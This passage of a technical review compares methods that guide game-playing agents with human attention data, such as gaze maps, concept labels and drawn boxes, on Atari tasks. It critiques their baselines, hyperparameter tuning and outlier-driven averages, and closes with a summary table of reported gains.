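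Ji and colleagues do not report results for Concept-PPO's network without supervision (ψ = 0) or across a range of ψ values, so it is unknown how much supervision lowers its return, if at all. The published Seaquest scores are equally consistent with the network reaching 438 or 900 points without supervision.

Ji and colleagues attribute the gains to attention guidance, which they say helps the agent focus on relevant information and ignore distractors. This is plausible, but the self-attention or the different encoder could also have produced the same scores. Changing unlabelled parts of the screen for agents trained with and without attention supervision would test the distractor explanation.

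In Pong, the highest possible return is 21 and ordinary PPO already averaged 20.6, so no method could have gained more than 0.4 points. The small drop is within the range of chance. This ceiling explains the result more simply than the reason they give, which is that Pong's graphics have few objects and little decoration for guidance to filter out. The result therefore provides very little evidence about whether supervision helps, and none about whether it helps less in simple games.

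### Blurring what people left unmarked

Guan and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison within reinforcement learning, testing EXPAND on five tasks. In Pixel-Taxi, a small grid world, the agent has to pick up the right passenger and drive to the destination. The passengers start in random places, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a location. The other tasks were Pong, Asterix, a version of Enduro limited to 1,000 steps, and the first room of Montezuma's Revenge.

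All the agents learned from the game's reward with a variant of DQN. After every fourth episode, a trainer also reviewed a recording of the agent's play, marked its actions as good or bad and drew boxes around the relevant objects. In the main experiments, this trainer was a program that used a previously trained agent to judge the actions and hand-written rules to draw the boxes.

The baseline, DQN-Feedback, had the same network and received the same marks but no boxes. Comparing against it isolates the effect of the boxes much better than comparing Concept-PPO with ordinary PPO isolates the effect of Concept-PPO's guide. Guan and colleagues also averaged each result over five training runs.

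The EXPAND paper reports scores mainly as learning curves, so exact differences in return are not available. EXPAND clearly beat DQN-Feedback on four tasks and matched it on Montezuma's Revenge. On Pixel-Taxi and Pong, it reached a nearly optimal policy with 35% fewer samples. In Enduro, it consistently scored above 60 after 80,000 samples, while DQN-TAMER, an earlier method that learns from good and bad marks, needed 120,000. These gains are in learning speed and don't show that EXPAND would reach a higher return after long training.

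Two methods that use an explanation loss performed worse. Attention-Align failed on all five tasks. Ex-AGIL, which masks the agent's input with predicted boxes, beat DQN-Feedback only on Pong and lowered performance in the more visually complex games.

Guan and colleagues checked whether blurring helps regardless of what the boxes contain. They blurred entire frames in one test and cropped frames at random in another, using only frames the trainer had marked. Neither helped, and on some tasks they made the agent perform worse. The information in the boxes therefore matters, at least when a program draws them accurately.

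Learning from the trainer's marks on blurred frames and penalising changes in the Q-values each beat DQN-Feedback when used alone, and using both worked best. Results differed only slightly between one, five and twelve blurred copies per frame.

Three graduate students then replaced the program in a trial on Enduro. Tracking software highlighted the lanes and cars, and the students added or removed boxes. Within a 30-minute limit, they gave an average of 2,026 marks with boxes for EXPAND and 2,405 marks without boxes for DQN-Feedback, a difference of only 16%. EXPAND still learned significantly better from the same amount of human time. The trial covered one game with three training runs per method, but it is rare evidence that people can supply boxes with little extra time while an agent is learning.

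### Why blurring did better

Guan and colleagues blame Ex-AGIL's weak results partly on its predictor, which may draw the wrong boxes on unfamiliar frames and so mask the policy's input badly. They add that the boxes don't constrain the policy directly. They expect EXPAND to be more stable than Attention-Align because other researchers have successfully used altered copies of frames in reinforcement learning for years.

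Guan and colleagues suspect that matching the boxes conflicted with seeking reward in Attention-Align, and comparing the losses shows how it could. If a Pong agent played perfectly using only the ball and its own paddle, blurring the background wouldn't change its Q-values, so EXPAND's penalty would be zero. Attention-Align would penalise the same agent, because the program also drew a box around the opponent's paddle and the agent's map leaves it out. To reduce that loss, the agent would have to attend to something it doesn't need.

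EXPAND restricts only the agent's use of information outside the boxes. If the boxes contain everything the best policy needs, that policy incurs no penalty, so supervision need not reduce the highest achievable return. If the trainer leaves an important object out of the boxes, EXPAND trains the agent to ignore it.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the difference between the two kinds of loss. Attention-Align's network includes an attention module that DQN-Feedback lacks, and Guan and colleagues report no run of that network with ψ = 0. The module, the loss or the untuned weight of 0.1 could each have caused the failure. The result is evidence against this implementation, but it doesn't show that supervising attention can't work in reinforcement learning.

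### Earlier gains in imitation learning

Reported gains are much larger in imitation learning, and they cover more games. Zhang and colleagues applied AGIL, which adds a copy of the frame masked with predicted gaze, to the 20 games of Atari-HEAD, and tested each agent over 500 episodes per game. AGIL scored higher than plain imitation in 19 games, with an average gain of 115%. *Selective Eye-gaze Augmentation To Enhance Imitation Learning In Atari Games* (2020) cites this figure as evidence that gaze is effective.

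Much of that average comes from Breakout, where the score rose from 1.3 to 16.1, a gain of 1,138%. Human players averaged 440 on the same game. Without Breakout, the average gain is 62%. The median gain over all 20 games is 52%. In Freeway, HERO and Space Invaders the gain was below 0.5%, and in Enduro the score fell by 6%.

Because AGIL has a larger network, plain imitation is not a matched baseline. Saran and colleagues compared AGIL and their own coverage loss with the two-stack network without gaze on the same 20 games, using either 15 or 300 minutes of human play and 30 test episodes per game. The table shows the gains over plain imitation, with medians worked out from the scores for individual games:

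| Method | 15 minutes: mean | 15 minutes: median | 300 minutes: mean | 300 minutes: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stacks, no gaze | 1% | 0% | 28% | 14% |
| AGIL | 10% | 8% | 52% | 9% |
| Coverage loss | 95% | 47% | 86% | 57% |

With 300 minutes of play, the larger network produced more than half of AGIL's average gain without gaze data. AGIL beat this control in nine games, tied in one and lost in ten. Its higher average comes from a few large gains, such as in Venture, where AGIL scored 330 and the control scored 43. Changing the network can therefore raise scores considerably, which is why the missing ψ = 0 run matters so much for Concept-PPO.

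The coverage loss doesn't have this problem because it adds no learnable parameters, and plain imitation is the same network at ψ = 0. The loss improved scores in 19 of the 20 games with 15 minutes of play and in all 20 with 300 minutes. With 15 minutes of play, the score in Montezuma's Revenge rose from 100 to 1,200 points, and excluding this game lowers the average gain from 95% to 42%.

Tuning the weight of the coverage loss probably inflates these gains. Saran and colleagues tried seven weights, while plain imitation has no such weight to tune. If the loss had no effect and scores varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 20%, the best of seven runs would beat a typical run by about 27% on average. Saran and colleagues name the need for extensive tuning as a limitation.

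Scores do seem to vary this much. Plain imitation scored lower with 300 minutes of play than with 15 in eight of the 20 games. In Alien, its score fell from 1,575 to 694. Some of this may be because the larger set mixes the habits of several players, but such drops still make a 50% gain in any one game hard to trust without repeated training.

### Whether the guide has to be human

Saran and colleagues also tested the coverage loss on agents that learn from screen recordings without the player's actions. These agents first learn to infer the actions from changes between frames and then imitate them. As a control, the researchers replaced the gaze map with a map of whatever moved between the first and last of the four input frames, which takes no human effort to produce.

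With 300 minutes of play, the average gain was 344% with gaze and 213% with motion. Saran and colleagues conclude that gaze contains useful information beyond motion. But the difference depends on Centipede, where the score rose from 184 to 8,391 with gaze and to 3,668 with motion. Over the other 16 games for which both percentages exist, the average gain was 108% with either map. With 15 minutes of play and without Centipede, the average gain over 12 games was modestly higher with gaze (131%) than with motion (112%).

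Many of these agents hardly played. In Name This Game, the agents with gaze and with motion both scored exactly 2,770 in every episode, and in Ms. Pac-Man both scored exactly 210, probably because they had fallen into the same fixed routine. The motion control therefore needs repeating on agents that play competently. Nobody has run it with Concept-PPO.

Saran and colleagues also combined gaze with reinforcement learning. They used T-REX, which learns a reward function from demonstrations ranked from worst to best, and applied the coverage loss to the network that computes the reward. A PPO agent then trained on that reward. With 30 minutes of play, the average gain was 390%, with a standard error of 204 percentage points. That average includes a gain of 3,567% in Frostbite, where the score rose from 1 point to 37. The median over the 16 games with a defined percentage was 71%.

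Some of the gains were also large in absolute terms. The score rose from 46 to 387 on Breakout and from 5,023 to 66,445 on Asterix, but fell from 967 to 577 on Ms. Pac-Man. These results don't carry over directly to Concept-PPO, because the PPO agent's own attention map was unsupervised and gaze was used to help infer the player's goal. Concept-PPO receives the real game score as its reward, so the goal doesn't need to be inferred.

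### Later results

Later work has not reproduced the large gains from the coverage loss. In the GABRIL experiments, the loss improved on plain imitation by an average of only 1.4% in the normal games. Different recordings of human play may explain part of the discrepancy, but the GABRIL experiments give the better estimate of what a new user should expect because they trained eight networks per method and game.

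Recent work has also tried to infer human attention without recording gaze or asking for labels. Krauss and Yairi (2025), in *Revealing Human Attention Patterns from Gameplay Analysis for Reinforcement Learning*, trained one network to mask the features of a frame and another to predict the player's action from what remained. They replaced the masked features with features from a randomly chosen frame, so the mask had to keep whatever the prediction needed. They could limit how much it kept, for example to 5% of the features.

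Krauss and Yairi trained these networks on Atari-HEAD recordings of six games, including Seaquest, Space Invaders and Enduro, and then used the masks to guide reinforcement learning agents. The mask selects the agent's input instead of supervising its attention, so the agent has no explanation loss. They report slightly better and more stable learning than the baselines, and significantly better results than with masks based on recent gaze.

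If that advantage over gaze holds up, it supports the concern that an eye tracker misses things the player noticed at the edge of vision or remembered. A mask inferred from actions can include those things. It would also take much less work to produce than concept labels, since it needs only recordings of people playing, but it can include confounders.

### The results side by side

The next table lists these results. Percentages are changes in return relative to an agent without the human guide, and an increase can be attributed to the guide only in rows marked "yes" in the last column. For methods without an explanation loss, that column refers to the same network without the guide. The percentages come from different games, amounts of training and ways of averaging, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

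| Method | Learning type | Source of the guide | Change in return | Matched run with ψ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-PPO | Reinforcement learning | Concept labels, predicted for new frames | −2% to +76% on six games | No |
| Attention-Align | Reinforcement learning with good and bad marks | Boxes drawn by a program | No usable policy on five tasks | No |
| Ex-AGIL | Reinforcement learning with good and bad marks | Boxes drawn by a program, predicted for new frames | Better on Pong, worse in more complex games | No |
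| EXPAND | Reinforcement learning with good and bad marks | Boxes drawn by a program or by people | Faster learning on four tasks, no gain on the fifth | Yes |
| Masks from human play | Reinforcement learning | Maps inferred from players' actions | Slight gain | No explanation loss |
| T-REX with coverage loss | Learned reward, then reinforcement learning | Predicted gaze | Median +71% with 30 minutes of play | Yes, for the reward network |
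| Coverage loss | Imitation learning | Predicted gaze | Median +47% and +57%; mean +1.4% in the later test | Yes |
| AGIL | Imitation learning | Predicted gaze | Median +52% at first, then +8% and +9%; mean +3.5% in the later test | Yes, in the test by Saran and colleagues |
| GABRIL | Imitation learning | Recorded gaze | Mean +13% | Yes |
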